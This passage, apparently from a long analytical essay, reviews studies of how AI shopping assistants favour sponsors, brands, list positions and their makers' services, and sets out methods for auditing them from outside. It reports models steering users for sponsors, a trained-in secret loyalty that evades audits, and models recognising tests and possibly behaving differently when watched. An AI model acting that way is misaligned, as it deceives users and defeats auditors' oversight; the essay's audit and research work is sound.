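The study is small and synthetic. Its author invented the customers and their preferences, one model wrote all the questions, and all 40 cases, across four types of product, compare two products that are each strong where the other is weak. The result shows that slanted questions can work, but not that any company uses them. The mild incentive did not lead the model to slant its questions. The flight experiment had a different result, but its instructions asked the model to favour sponsors, while the instructions here asked it to stay helpful.

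### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also tested what customers can do themselves by adding one of four short requests to the customer's message in the flight experiment and measuring how often the models still recommended the sponsor.

| Request added by the customer | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
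| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The request for a table worked best, and changing the grading model hardly affected this result. But the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest flight, and that instruction worked almost as well without a table. So the experiment doesn't show how much the table itself contributed.

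When two flights cost the same, an instruction to pick the cheapest doesn't determine which one to book. A table of the flights could still help a customer who reads it, because the customer can see the tie and choose. It would help much less if the customer's agent books the flight unattended.

Customers could still ask the assistant to disregard sponsorship when the options are equally good. If the request worked, the sponsor's share should fall to what it would be without the instruction to favour it, perhaps about half, rather than to zero. Customers would also have to know to ask, and few would think of it if they didn't know the assistant had sponsors.

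### What a test with real ties would need

None of these experiments was designed to give a model two equally good options and tell it that one was sponsored. The flights differed in price, and the sponsored books were equal to the others only on average. The study of slanted questions included customers who cared equally about the two features on which the products differed, so some of its cases were probably near-ties, but the published results don't separate them from the rest.

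The flight experiment could test ties if both tickets had the same price and matching schedules. Currently, some of the flights arrive more than two hours apart, and one has an extra stop. Products from a real shop are harder to match. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) pairs products from the same category that have the same rating and prices within 50% of each other. That gives realistic pairs for studying how agents respond to ratings, prices and nudges, but a $40 kettle and a $60 kettle could count as a match. It would be simpler to offer the same model of kettle from two shops on identical terms.

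The test would also need a control group in which the prompt doesn't mention sponsors. Models can favour a familiar name or the first item on a list without any instruction, so testers can't assume that choices would otherwise split evenly. Randomising the sponsor and the order of the shops in each trial would keep these biases from being mistaken for favouritism towards the sponsor. The model should also be allowed to answer that either shop will do.

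Researchers could then make the sponsor's kettle more expensive by 10 cents, 50 cents, $2 and so on. The price difference at which the model stops favouring the sponsor is its tolerance in practice. Repeating this with different fees would show whether the tolerance grows with the fee or stays the same. It would grow if the model were weighing the fee against the user's money. Researchers could also ask the model why it chose that shop and record whether it mentions the sponsorship.

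Researchers could tell human customers about the fee afterwards and offer them a free switch to the other shop. Because the two offers would be identical, anyone who switched would probably be objecting to the payment rather than the kettle.

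## Preferences models show without being told

An assistant with no instructions about shops could still buy from Alder in nine ties out of ten. Training makes language models tend to pick certain brands, positions in a list and companies' services, whether or not anyone intended this. A lopsided record of choices is therefore weak evidence of a hidden principal until someone has ruled out training as the cause.

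### Ten products that differ only in name

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) came close to testing exact ties. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The researchers had checked that neither web searches nor the models connected the invented names with a real product. The prompt described a shopper with oily skin and asked for one recommendation, without mentioning sponsors.

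If the name made no difference, the models would have picked the real brand about 10% of the time. They picked it in all 670 valid trials, across four types of product and two languages. The same happened with USB cables, where the real brand was Anker, and AA batteries, where it was Duracell.

This preference disappeared once a rival was slightly better. In head-to-head choices between a real and an invented skincare brand, the invented one won about 4% to 6% of the time when the products were identical. With the smallest advantage the researchers tested, it won 64% to 80% of the time. Interpolating between those results, they estimated that an invented brand would win half the time with a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower, or 1.6 times as many reviews. The models varied a lot. When the invented brand had the smallest advantage in rating, GPT-4o-mini chose it 92% of the time,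 but Claude chose it only 22% of the time.

When the researchers varied the products' quality as well as their names, brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in how the models ranked them, while price, ratings and reviews explained 82.4%. An auditor who averaged over all purchases might therefore conclude that brand hardly matters, and miss that it decides the choice when products are exactly tied.

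The reason for the models' choices is less clear. Each list had only one real brand, so a preference for CeraVe would look the same as a tendency to avoid unfamiliar names. Chu and Hou argue that it was not avoidance, because an unfamiliar brand would then have needed a large advantage to win. But that rules out only a strong aversion, and even a mild one could settle every exact tie. Their better argument is that Anker was harder to beat than Duracell, which a general aversion to unknown names would not explain, although this comparison involves only two brands. A list with two real brands would have been a more direct test.

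Picking the known brand may also be sensible. CeraVe has a record that a shopper can look up, and an unknown brand with 5,000 reviews might be a fake. A user who thinks this way would not consider the products equally good. This reasoning is weaker when two shops sell the same kettle, but a shop's reputation is still some evidence of whether the parcel will arrive.

A seller can also break the tie by adding a sentence to the product's description. When one invented brand's description falsely claimed that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a clinical trial had confirmed its effects, the brand beat the real one 73% of the time on otherwise identical terms. The models had no way to check the claims. When all nine invented brands made such claims, the real brand again won 94% of the time.

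### What the first place in a list is worth

When the options' names don't break a tie, their order in the list often does. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two products matched on price, rating and specifications, and swapped their order. GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of trials overall, and in about 65% when the descriptions gave it little reason to prefer either. When the descriptions contained no marketing claims and the prices were equal, every model almost always chose the first.

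Shuffling the list can completely hide a model's preference for the first option. A model that always picks the first shop will buy from Alder half the time if Alder is listed first half the time, so its choices will look random. An even split shows that the shop's name doesn't settle ties, but something else may. If list position settles them, the company that sets the order in a real product could decide every tie.

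The experiment in Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, was closer to real shopping. Agents looked at a mock store that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and picked one to buy. The researchers randomly changed each product's place, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, so they could measure the effect of each. All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on the columns. If all eight products were identical, each should sell 12.5% of the time. The published estimates imply quite different shares:

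| Model | Best place | Share there | Worst place | Share there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, any other column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chance of selection, from 10% to about 8% or 9%. An "Overall Pick" label raised it to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model.

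The two studies seem to disagree about how much position is worth. Allouah and colleagues estimate that, for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving from the bottom row to the top is worth about as much as halving the price. Buecheler and colleagues found that, for models that respond strongly to price, first place is worth at most 3.2% of the price, or $1.28 on a $40 kettle. The estimates probably differ because the products in Buecheler's test were identical, so a lower price made one of them plainly better. The eight products in Allouah's mock store differed in many ways, which made price less decisive and gave position more influence. If this explanation is right, list order can decide many choices that aren't exact ties when the options are hard to compare, as with the mountain and seaside holidays.

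When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, the top of the page kept most of its advantage. The advantage also remained when the agents received a plain text list with no page layout. However, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Newer models may depend less on position, since position swayed the agents in Wadi and Ma's study mainly at low reasoning effort.

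A deployer that lists Alder first leaves no trace of this in the model or its instructions. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a market on the assumption that position outweighs both quality and price in an agent's choices. That assumption is probably too strong for ordinary purchases, but it's close to what Buecheler and colleagues observed for exact ties.

### Whether models favour their maker's services

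A skewed tie-break looks more suspicious when it benefits the company that built the model. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favor their makers in 20 programming tasks. Each task needed an outside service, such as file storage or speech-to-text, that several companies offer in comparable form. The prompts left the choice of company to the model.

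They tested ten models from companies with a stake in one of these services and three from companies without one (DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI). OpenAI's models counted as tied to Microsoft's services as well as OpenAI's own, because of the two companies' partnership. Each model's score is

how often it chose its own company's services − how often the three control models chose them.

For example, Amazon's Nova Pro used Amazon services in 37.9% of its answers. The controls averaged 25.7%, so Nova Pro's score is the difference, 12.2 percentage points.

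The controls are necessary because all the models tend to choose some of the same services. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) found that seven models from different makers all leaned towards Google and Amazon. DeepSeek's model used a Google service in 98.6% of its answers to speech-recognition tasks, though DeepSeek has no obvious reason to promote Google. The same result from a Google model would have looked like self-promotion.

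The table shows how far each model went beyond the controls. In the agentic version, the model used tools to write a ten-file program, and the score covers the four files that match the single-answer tasks.

| Model | Company | Single answers | Agentic work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.5 (could be chance) | +6.9 |
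| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested |

Six of the ten models favoured their own company in single answers by more than chance would explain, but two used its services significantly less than the controls did. Amazon's two models went in opposite directions, which would be odd if Amazon had deliberately trained its models to promote its cloud business, since it would gain from both models favouring it.

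Listing the alternatives in the prompt sometimes reduced the models' preferences. In single answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for Google was about 30 points without a list and disappeared with one. In agentic work, it stayed at 39 points with or without a list. A list increased Nova Pro's preference for Amazon in single answers but reduced it in agentic work.

Part of the increase in agentic work may come from early choices carrying over. After Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google services made up 90% of what it used in four later files, even though their tasks did not depend on that choice. The convenience of a single account and bill can be a good reason for a programmer to stay with one company, but it probably doesn't explain all of this, because the control models switched much more often in comparable cases. A shopping agent would show the same pattern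 if it settled one tie in Alder's favour and then kept going back to Alder for everything else.

The services are comparable but not identical, so the choices between them were near-ties at best. Catal and colleagues also warn that their results are not evidence of intent.

### Recommending Claude but not Chrome

The results differ for consumer brands. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But models did not favour their developers' other products. Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

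The models also moved away from market leaders in general. When Parikh asked them to name a running shoe brand, the most common answer was Nike, but when he asked for a recommendation, it was Brooks. He then asked which of the recommended brands they would pick, and the most common choice differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories. The models mostly agreed on the replacement, such as Firefox for Chrome and Singapore Airlines for Delta. This makes it less likely that Chu and Hou's models simply preferred the most famous name. They may favour brands they recognise, then use some other standard to choose among them.

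Parikh traced this shift in three families of open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. After learning from ordinary text, the models already tended to complete sentences of advice with the recommended brands. Training on examples of good replies mostly didn't change which brands they picked from a fixed list. Their picks changed much more during preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the kind marked as better more likely. It raised the chance of picking the recommended brand over the market leader by 24, 16 and 11 points in the three families.

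The training data contained almost no examples that could have taught the models these picks. In 260,000 pairs used for two of the families, he found only three in which the better answer to a request for advice recommended one of these brands. The same training also changed choices unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, one model said pesto 5% of the time before any of this training and 67% afterwards.

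He suspects the preferences come from the models that judge which answers are better. GPT-4o had rated the answers used in one family's preference training, and that training moved the family's picks about 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. The estimate is imprecise, and a similar test on the other two families found no clear effect. If he is right, one company's model can pass its brand preferences to another company's model without either company intending it. All three families come from one research lab, so commercial developers' models may acquire their preferences differently.

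These preferences are stable. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models recommended their favourite brand in 70% to 76% of answers, across different users and wordings. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that all 12 models it tested also favoured products from some shopping websites over others.

### Telling a model which model it is

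A model's preference for its maker can depend on whether its instructions say which model it is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of positive and negative words and had them write one of two AI models' names next to each. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT over Claude for 90% of the words and over Gemini for 98%. The preference vanished when the researchers used OpenAI's interface for programmers, which did not tell the model which one it was.

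Adding a line that identified the model as ChatGPT brought the preference back. When the line identified it as Gemini or Claude, GPT-4o favoured that name for more than 99% of the words. It also favoured OpenAI over Google for 98% of words when told it was ChatGPT, and for 10% when told it was a rival model. The same effect appeared with an invented model and an invented company.

The researchers also asked for advice on realistic decisions, which are closer to purchases than word lists are. In one test, GPT-4o rated a proposal for security software that ran on either GPT or Gemini. Under the ChatGPT identity, the average rating was 5.74 out of 7 for the GPT version and 5.62 for the Gemini version. Under the Gemini identity, the averages were 5.60 for the GPT version and 5.88 for the Gemini version. These differences are small, but a small difference is enough to decide between otherwise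 equal options. Instructing the model to be neutral had little effect.

Deployers routinely begin their instructions by telling the model what it is. A line such as "You are Alder's shopping assistant" might therefore lead the model to favour Alder when the options are equally good, even without an instruction to prefer Alder. This is only a possibility, because Lehr and colleagues did not test shops.

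For *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI systems for uses such as coding and mathematics. On average, the models placed their own company's systems 0.2 positions higher than benchmark scores would justify, equivalent to moving up one place in every fifth ranking. OpenAI's models did this most. Benchmarks leave out things like price and speed, so part of the gap may be justified.

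### Why the results differ

Most of these studies found some preference for the company that made the model, but the size of that preference ranged from 39 points to below zero, partly because the studies measured different things.

The preference for a company's own assistant may come from what the model has learned about its identity. Developers commonly train models to give their own name, and Lehr and colleagues found that an identity alone can create a preference. It may also be reasonable for Claude to recommend itself to someone already using it.

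Code is different because the user asks for a working program and may never notice which company's service it uses. The model may fall back on whichever service is most familiar. If Google trains its models on more of its own documentation than other developers do, its models could favour Google's services without anyone planning it. Catal and colleagues did not test this explanation. Developers may also check their models' explicit recommendations for self-promotion more carefully than the services in generated programs. Google may have particular reason to do so, because regulators have repeatedly fined it over how it treats its own products. That could explain why its models were unenthusiastic about Chrome, but this is only a guess.

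Some apparent self-preference is a preference that models share for model-written text. Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between product descriptions written by people and by language models, and the models mostly chose the model-written ones. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results and found that models favoured their own writing in particular by about 2 percentage points, which could be chance. But all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the analysis uses public data that others can check. If shopping agents behave the same way, many different assistants could choose a seller's product over equally good ones because a language model wrote its listing.

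Żatuchin also cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 models judged pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's, so even in ties, a model won't necessarily prefer its own answer.

### When the deployer finds out

Suppose a deployer finds from its records that its assistant buys from Alder in 90% of ties with Birch. Nobody intended this, and the model seems to have picked it up in training. Alder pays the deployer $2 per sale and Birch pays nothing, so the deployer leaves the assistant as it is. Has the deployer become a hidden principal?

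One answer is yes, from the day the deployer decided to leave the bias alone. Until then the $2 didn't affect which shop won, but afterwards the bias continues because it is profitable. The test is what the deployer would have done if the assistant had favoured Birch. If it would have fixed that within a week, its interest in the $2 now explains why Alder keeps winning, and users don't know about that interest.

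The other answer is that failing to correct a bias is different from creating one. Every model has some biases like this, and removing one can introduce another. Retraining is expensive, and the user loses nothing in a true tie. Blaming deployers for biases they know about would also give them a reason not to look for any, since a deployer that had never checked its records would earn the same income from Alder and avoid the blame.

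The second answer is strongest when the bias is hard to remove, or when the deployer would have left it alone whichever shop it favoured. It is weak when the bias is easy to remove. If Alder wins because it comes first in the list, the deployer can shuffle the list, and if the deployer refuses because of the $2, it matters little that it kept the bias rather than caused it. The worry about discouraging checks doesn't justify keeping a bias after finding it, and is a better argument for requiring every deployer to check.

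The deployer could also start to profit from the bias after discovering it. Suppose neither shop pays anything at first. The deployer sees the assistant's bias toward Alder, which wins 90% of ties, and asks Alder for $2 a sale, hinting that it might otherwise correct it. If Alder agrees, it is paying to keep the bias in place. Both companies' interests then shape the assistant's choice, even though its instructions and behavior haven't changed.

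A less obvious case is a deployer choosing between two versions of a model. A new version can reverse an old bias, as the Gemini update shows. If users like both versions equally and the deployer releases the one that earns more in commissions, it has broken the tie in its own interest. That choice then determines which shop the model picks in thousands of other ties. The deployer may not know which shops benefit, because it compared only the revenue.

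The company that benefits may also be different from the one that deploys the model. If a small travel site builds its assistant on a Google model that favours Google's services, the site may gain nothing and have no way to retrain the model. Google would benefit from the bias and be the one able to fix it. If the site learned of the bias, it could still tell its users, and Google's influence on the choice would then no longer be hidden.

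## How to test for a favoured party from outside

An outsider can give the assistant many choices between equally good options and count what it picks, even though they can't read the deployer's instructions or its contracts with shops. A consumer group, a regulator or Birch could run such an audit.

### What the audit tests

The hypothesis is that, given equal value to the user, the choice does not depend on who gains from it. For Alder and Birch, this means

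P(picks Alder when Alder pays the deployer) = P(picks Alder when Birch pays instead).

The hypothesis can be true even if both probabilities are 90%. For example, it is true of an assistant that takes shops in alphabetical order and so always buys from Alder, whoever pays.

The most direct test is to change who pays the deployer and see whether the AI's choices change, but outsiders can rarely do this. A cooperating shop could join the deployer's fee programme in some months and leave it in others, and the auditor could check whether the shop got a larger share of tied purchases in the months it paid. But joining may also change the shop's offer. Merchants that joined Instant Checkout paid OpenAI a fee and also got a quicker checkout, so either could have explained a rise in their sales.

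Most audits use a swap test, which exchanges the names or owners of two options, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the choice follows the name. This shows only whether the shop's name makes a difference. If it does, the auditor still has to find out whether the favoured shops are the ones that pay.

### Four versions of one choice

The auditor starts with a matched pair, two options that meet the same requirements but benefit different parties. For the kettle, both options are the same model at the same price, with the same delivery date and returns policy. Their descriptions should be as similar as possible, because wording can determine the choice. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), for example, measured how providers' descriptions of their software tools affect which tool a model picks.

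Small differences in wording can remain, because the swap cancels them out. Call the two listings X and Y. The auditor shows the assistant four versions of the choice, each in a new conversation:

| Version | First in the list | Second in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, sold by Alder | Y, sold by Birch |
| 2 | Y, sold by Birch | X, sold by Alder |
| 3 | X, sold by Birch | Y, sold by Alder |
| 4 | Y, sold by Alder | X, sold by Birch |

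An assistant that always takes the first shop buys from Alder in versions 1 and 4, and one that prefers wording X buys from Alder in versions 1 and 2, so Alder gets half the sales in either case. An assistant that chooses Alder for its name buys from it in all four versions. With a longer list, the auditor can move the last item to the top and repeat until every item has been in every position.

Hiding the names is a useful extra check. If Alder's real listing wins just as often when the seller is identified only as "a shop", something in the listing other than the name explains its success.

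When swapping names, an auditor should use the form the real product displays, whether that is a brand name or a web address, because the form can change the result. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models content with the same meaning under different source names. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it saw the name, but only 53% of the time when it saw the organisation's handle on X.

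In a swap test, the auditor writes the list, so the test can't detect a deployer that lists Alder first because Alder pays it to. To catch this, the auditor also has to make ordinary requests in the real product and record which shops appear, in what order, and which one the AI picks. If the agent asks for approval before paying, the auditor can note the shop on the approval screen and cancel.

Many auditors send their questions through the API, the connection that a company offers to programmers, because it is easier than using the real product. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by sending 117 real shopping questions, three times each, to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and, a fraction of a second later, to the matching APIs. For the same question, only 12% of the websites cited by ChatGPT or its API appeared in both answers.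 For Gemini, the figure was 15%.

Some of that gap may be ordinary variation, since the recommendations often changed even when the researchers repeated a question in the same product. They also couldn't confirm that the ChatGPT website used the same model as the API. Any auditor faces these problems, which make an even split through the API weak evidence that the product is neutral.

### How many picks it takes

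If the name makes no difference, Alder should win about 50% of the picks in a swap test. The number of picks an auditor needs depends on how far the true rate is from 50%. A common standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. "Two-sided" means that the test looks for a bias towards either shop. If there is no bias, it raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and if there is a bias of the stated size, it finds it 80% of the time. For a true rate *p*, the number of independent picks required is roughly

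n = [(0.98 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

The last column below uses the earlier example of 3 million near-tied purchases a month and a fee of 2 euros.

| True rate for the favoured shop | Independent picks needed | Extra fees a month |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | €600,000 |
| 55% | 783 | €300,000 |
| 51% | about 19,600 | €60,000 |

Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of picks a tester needs to detect it, but only halves its value to the deployer. A deployer could therefore keep a bias that is profitable but too small for most outsiders to find. A large bias is easier to find: if one shop wins 90% of ties, a tester can detect that in about a dozen picks.

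Smaller samples are easy to misread. An auditor who checks the 400 or so purchases mentioned earlier would detect a 55% bias only about half the time, and one who checks 194 would miss it about seven times in ten. So if Alder wins 97 of 194, the auditor should not report that the assistant is neutral, but that the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 57%.

### Why repeated runs count for less

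If an auditor collects the 783 picks by asking one question 783 times, and the model gives nearly the same answer every time, the auditor learns little beyond how the model answers that question. In the extreme case, where a group of answers is perfectly correlated, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the group as a single observation.

For less extreme cases, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

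1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of answers per question and ρ is how strongly answers to the same question agree, from 0 (no more than answers to different questions) to 1 (completely). Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers they are worth.

Suppose an auditor asks 80 questions 10 times each, and the correlation between picks on the same question, ρ, is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 800 picks are worth about 145 independent ones, which is too few to detect even a 60% rate. Asking 783 different questions once each would have taken 17 fewer queries and been enough to detect a 55% rate.

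The four versions in a swap test also belong together, so the auditor should count them as one group.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) is an example of a study with too few cases. Liu simulated a travel site whose assistant recommends holiday packages. For each traveller and package, one message came from a model told it was selling for commission, and the other was a plain factual template. A second model read the messages, and a fixed rule decided whether the traveller accepted. Liu used 143 cases near the threshold between accepting and declining.

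When a Qwen model read the messages, the sales version raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points, more than chance would explain. When a Llama model read them, the increase was 3.5 points, a net change of five cases. Even if all five moved in the same direction, that isn't convincing, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in 16. Liu then extended the test to 270 cases. Eight changed, all towards acceptance, and eight tosses all land the same way only one time in 128.

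The second result is much stronger. But adding cases after an unclear result makes a false alarm more likely, so an auditor should fix the number of cases in advance.

### When nobody knows who pays

An auditor who doesn't know which shops pay the deployer can test them all, but this raises the risk of a false alarm. If the assistant favours nobody, testing 20 shops at the 5% significance level gives about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. An auditor who then publishes only the positive result will accuse an innocent shop.

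The simplest fix is to divide the 5% by the number of shops. For 20 shops, this raises the number of picks needed to detect a 60% rate from 194 to about 370 per shop. A less strict method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of all alarms. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply this method or a stricter one, and it includes every comparison in the correction so that users can't correct only the ones they want to report.

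These tests don't help find a favoured party that isn't on the list. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that auditors failed to find a trained-in loyalty when they did not know which party to test for.

### A full audit of 12 agents

*Source Preference in the Wild*, from October 2026, is the most complete example of these methods. It tested 12 models on 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. Each model searched the live web and received up to 10 results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. It then chose which result or results to show the user.

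To find matched pairs, the researchers listed the requirements in each request, such as a colour or a maximum price. They then used another language model to check which requirements each result met, without showing it which website the result came from. Two results from different websites formed a pair if they met exactly the same requirements. For example, a result in the right colour but above the maximum price did not match one that was within the price limit but in the wrong colour.

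The researchers then rotated each list until every result had appeared in every position. They compared the results in pairs, one position at a time, by checking whether the model chose each result when it was in that position. If the model chose only one of the two, that result won. If it chose both or neither, the comparison was a draw.

A website's share of wins would be misleading, because some websites mostly meet weak rivals. The researchers therefore used a Bradley–Terry rating, a method similar to those that rank chess players. Theirs is a version that allows for draws, which statisticians call ties. It works like this:

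1. Give every website a strength, with 1 for a typical website.
2. When Alder meets Birch, make the chances of an Alder win, a Birch win and a draw proportional to Alder's strength, Birch's strength, and a number ν times the square root of the two strengths multiplied together. A larger ν means more draws.
3. Search for the strengths and the ν that make the actual results most probable.
4. Turn each strength into a preference score, which is the website's chance of beating a typical website minus its chance of losing to it.

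If Alder's strength is 4 and ν is 5, its chances of winning, losing and drawing against a typical website are in the ratio 4 to 1 to 10. Alder wins 27% of the time, loses 7% and draws 67%, so its score is +20 percentage points. The rating also predicts results between websites that never met. Across pairs of websites, the correlation between predicted and actual results was between 0.54 and 0.76, so some websites must do better or worse against particular rivals than a single rating predicts.

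Clustering matters because the shopping test's 86,362 comparisons for GPT-5.4 Nano came from only 1,373 requests. To measure uncertainty, the researchers drew whole requests at random, recalculated all the ratings, and repeated this 10,000 times. They labelled a website as preferred or avoided only if its rating was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

### Which websites the agents preferred

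Every model preferred some websites and avoided others in all three kinds of search. The table shows six of the most common shopping and hotel websites.

| Website | Range of scores across models | Models that preferred it | Models that avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | +11 to +25 | 12 | 0 |
| Amazon | −6 to +27 | 11 | 1 |
| eBay | −18 to +23 | 5 | 1 |
| Target | 0 to +12 | 2 | 0 |
| Booking.com | +6 to +21 | 10 | 0 |
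| Expedia | −21 to −3 | 0 | 6 |

These preferences also affected choices between unequal results. The researchers looked at pairs in which one result met every requirement the other met, plus one more, and counted only the cases in which the model chose exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, the typical model chose the worse one 68% of the time. When the websites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time, and when both were neutral, 19%.

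The judging model's mistakes could explain much of the 19%, since some of the "worse" results may have been just as good. They are unlikely to explain the gap between 68% and 2%, unless the judge consistently underrated the preferred websites. For users, this is the most worrying result in the study, because a rule that only broke ties would not have displaced the better result.

To find out whether the names themselves mattered, the researchers removed the web addresses and replaced website names in the text, then restored them in two steps. Restoring both raised the scores of preferred websites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided websites by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models in this test, the web address alone accounted for over 80% of the change.

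The researchers then ran a swap test with the same four versions as the kettle example. They took a result from a preferred website and an equally good one from an avoided website, removed the names from the text, and swapped their web addresses. If addresses had no effect, the preferred address would win 50% of the time.

| Kind of search | Lowest rate for the preferred address | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
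| Products | 60% (GPT-5.4 Nano) | 82% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Hotels | 51% (Llama 4 Scout) | 62% (GPT-5.4 Nano) |
| Academic papers | 54% (Qwen2.5 32B) | 61% (Llama 4 Maverick) |

Chance could explain three of the hotel results, but not the product or paper results. This is the study's best evidence that models respond to the name, because each result appeared equally often under both addresses. The test used only websites that the model already preferred or avoided, so a swap between two typical websites would probably have less effect.

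### When the auditor's tie isn't the user's

An auditor can match options only on the qualities they measure. In the shopping tests, YouTube's score was negative for every model, between −12 and −35. A video about a kettle can match the type, colour and size the user asked for, but the user can't buy the kettle from the video. Avoiding YouTube was therefore probably sensible, even though the method counts it as a preference between equally good results. The contrast between Walmart and Target is harder to explain this way, because both are general retailers.

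The judging model also saw only a title and an extract. It agreed with human annotators on 85% to 89% of requirements, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Some pairs therefore weren't really matched. Random mistakes would mostly add noise to the results, but if one website's extracts regularly left out a drawback, its products would look better than they were.

A swap test avoids most of these problems, because both shops get the same listings. But a shop's reputation, like a brand's, may matter to the user, especially if they have had good service there.

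An auditor could measure how much of the assistant's preference for Alder comes from Alder's reputation. The auditor would lower Birch's price until the assistant switched to Birch, then ask users how much extra they would pay to buy from Alder. If users would pay $1 more but the assistant stays with Alder until Birch is $5 cheaper, Alder's reputation explains only part of the preference.

The results also depend on which products are tested. Khan and colleagues found that models chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries. That difference is reasonable, but it means that an audit of laptops reveals little about which coffee sellers a model favours when the options are equally good. The models' stated preferences also often differed from their choices, so counting an assistant's choices is a better test than asking it which shops it favours.

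### Answers that change with the user

An assistant that remembers its users may answer the same question differently for each of them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a new browser profile for each chatbot question and did not log in. This makes results easier to compare but leaves out the effect of a user's history.

Evidence is mixed on how much the kind of user affects which brands a model recommends. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) cites research in which describing different kinds of buyers to a model significantly changed the brands it recommended. But the preferences found in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* held across questions suited to nine kinds of user, such as people on a budget and people who care about the environment. Both results can be true, because a model may recommend different products to budget and wealthy shoppers while still favouring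 the same few companies overall.

In both cases, the researchers described or imagined the users. A real product may also have data on what someone bought last month and whether they usually compare prices. If a deployer applied its tie-break rule only to people who never check other shops, testers using new accounts might not detect it. Real results shared by volunteers would be more likely to reveal the rule, although no two volunteers would have made the same request under the same conditions.

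### Assistants that recognise a test

Models can often tell when someone is testing them. *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. An auditor who reads the replies for signs of suspicion would therefore miss most of that suspicion.

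Whether this changes a model's behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews some studies in which awareness of a test made models behave more safely and others in which it had little effect. These studies are about safety, and a model that suspects a test may have no reason to choose a different kettle. But it might ignore an instruction to favour Alder if it thinks someone is checking for favouritism.

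The cleanest swap test is also the easiest to recognise as a test, since few real shoppers ask about two listings that are identical except for the shop. Placing the pair among eight ordinary results and using questions from real users would make the test less obvious, but would also bring back some of the differences the auditor wanted to remove.

The deployer's software can detect an audit even if the model doesn't. It could easily spot several hundred requests for the same kettle from one address, none ending in a purchase. A deployer that wanted to hide its tie-break rule could then turn the rule off for that address. Spreading the requests over many accounts and weeks makes the audit harder to detect but more expensive.

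### Why the favoured shop wins

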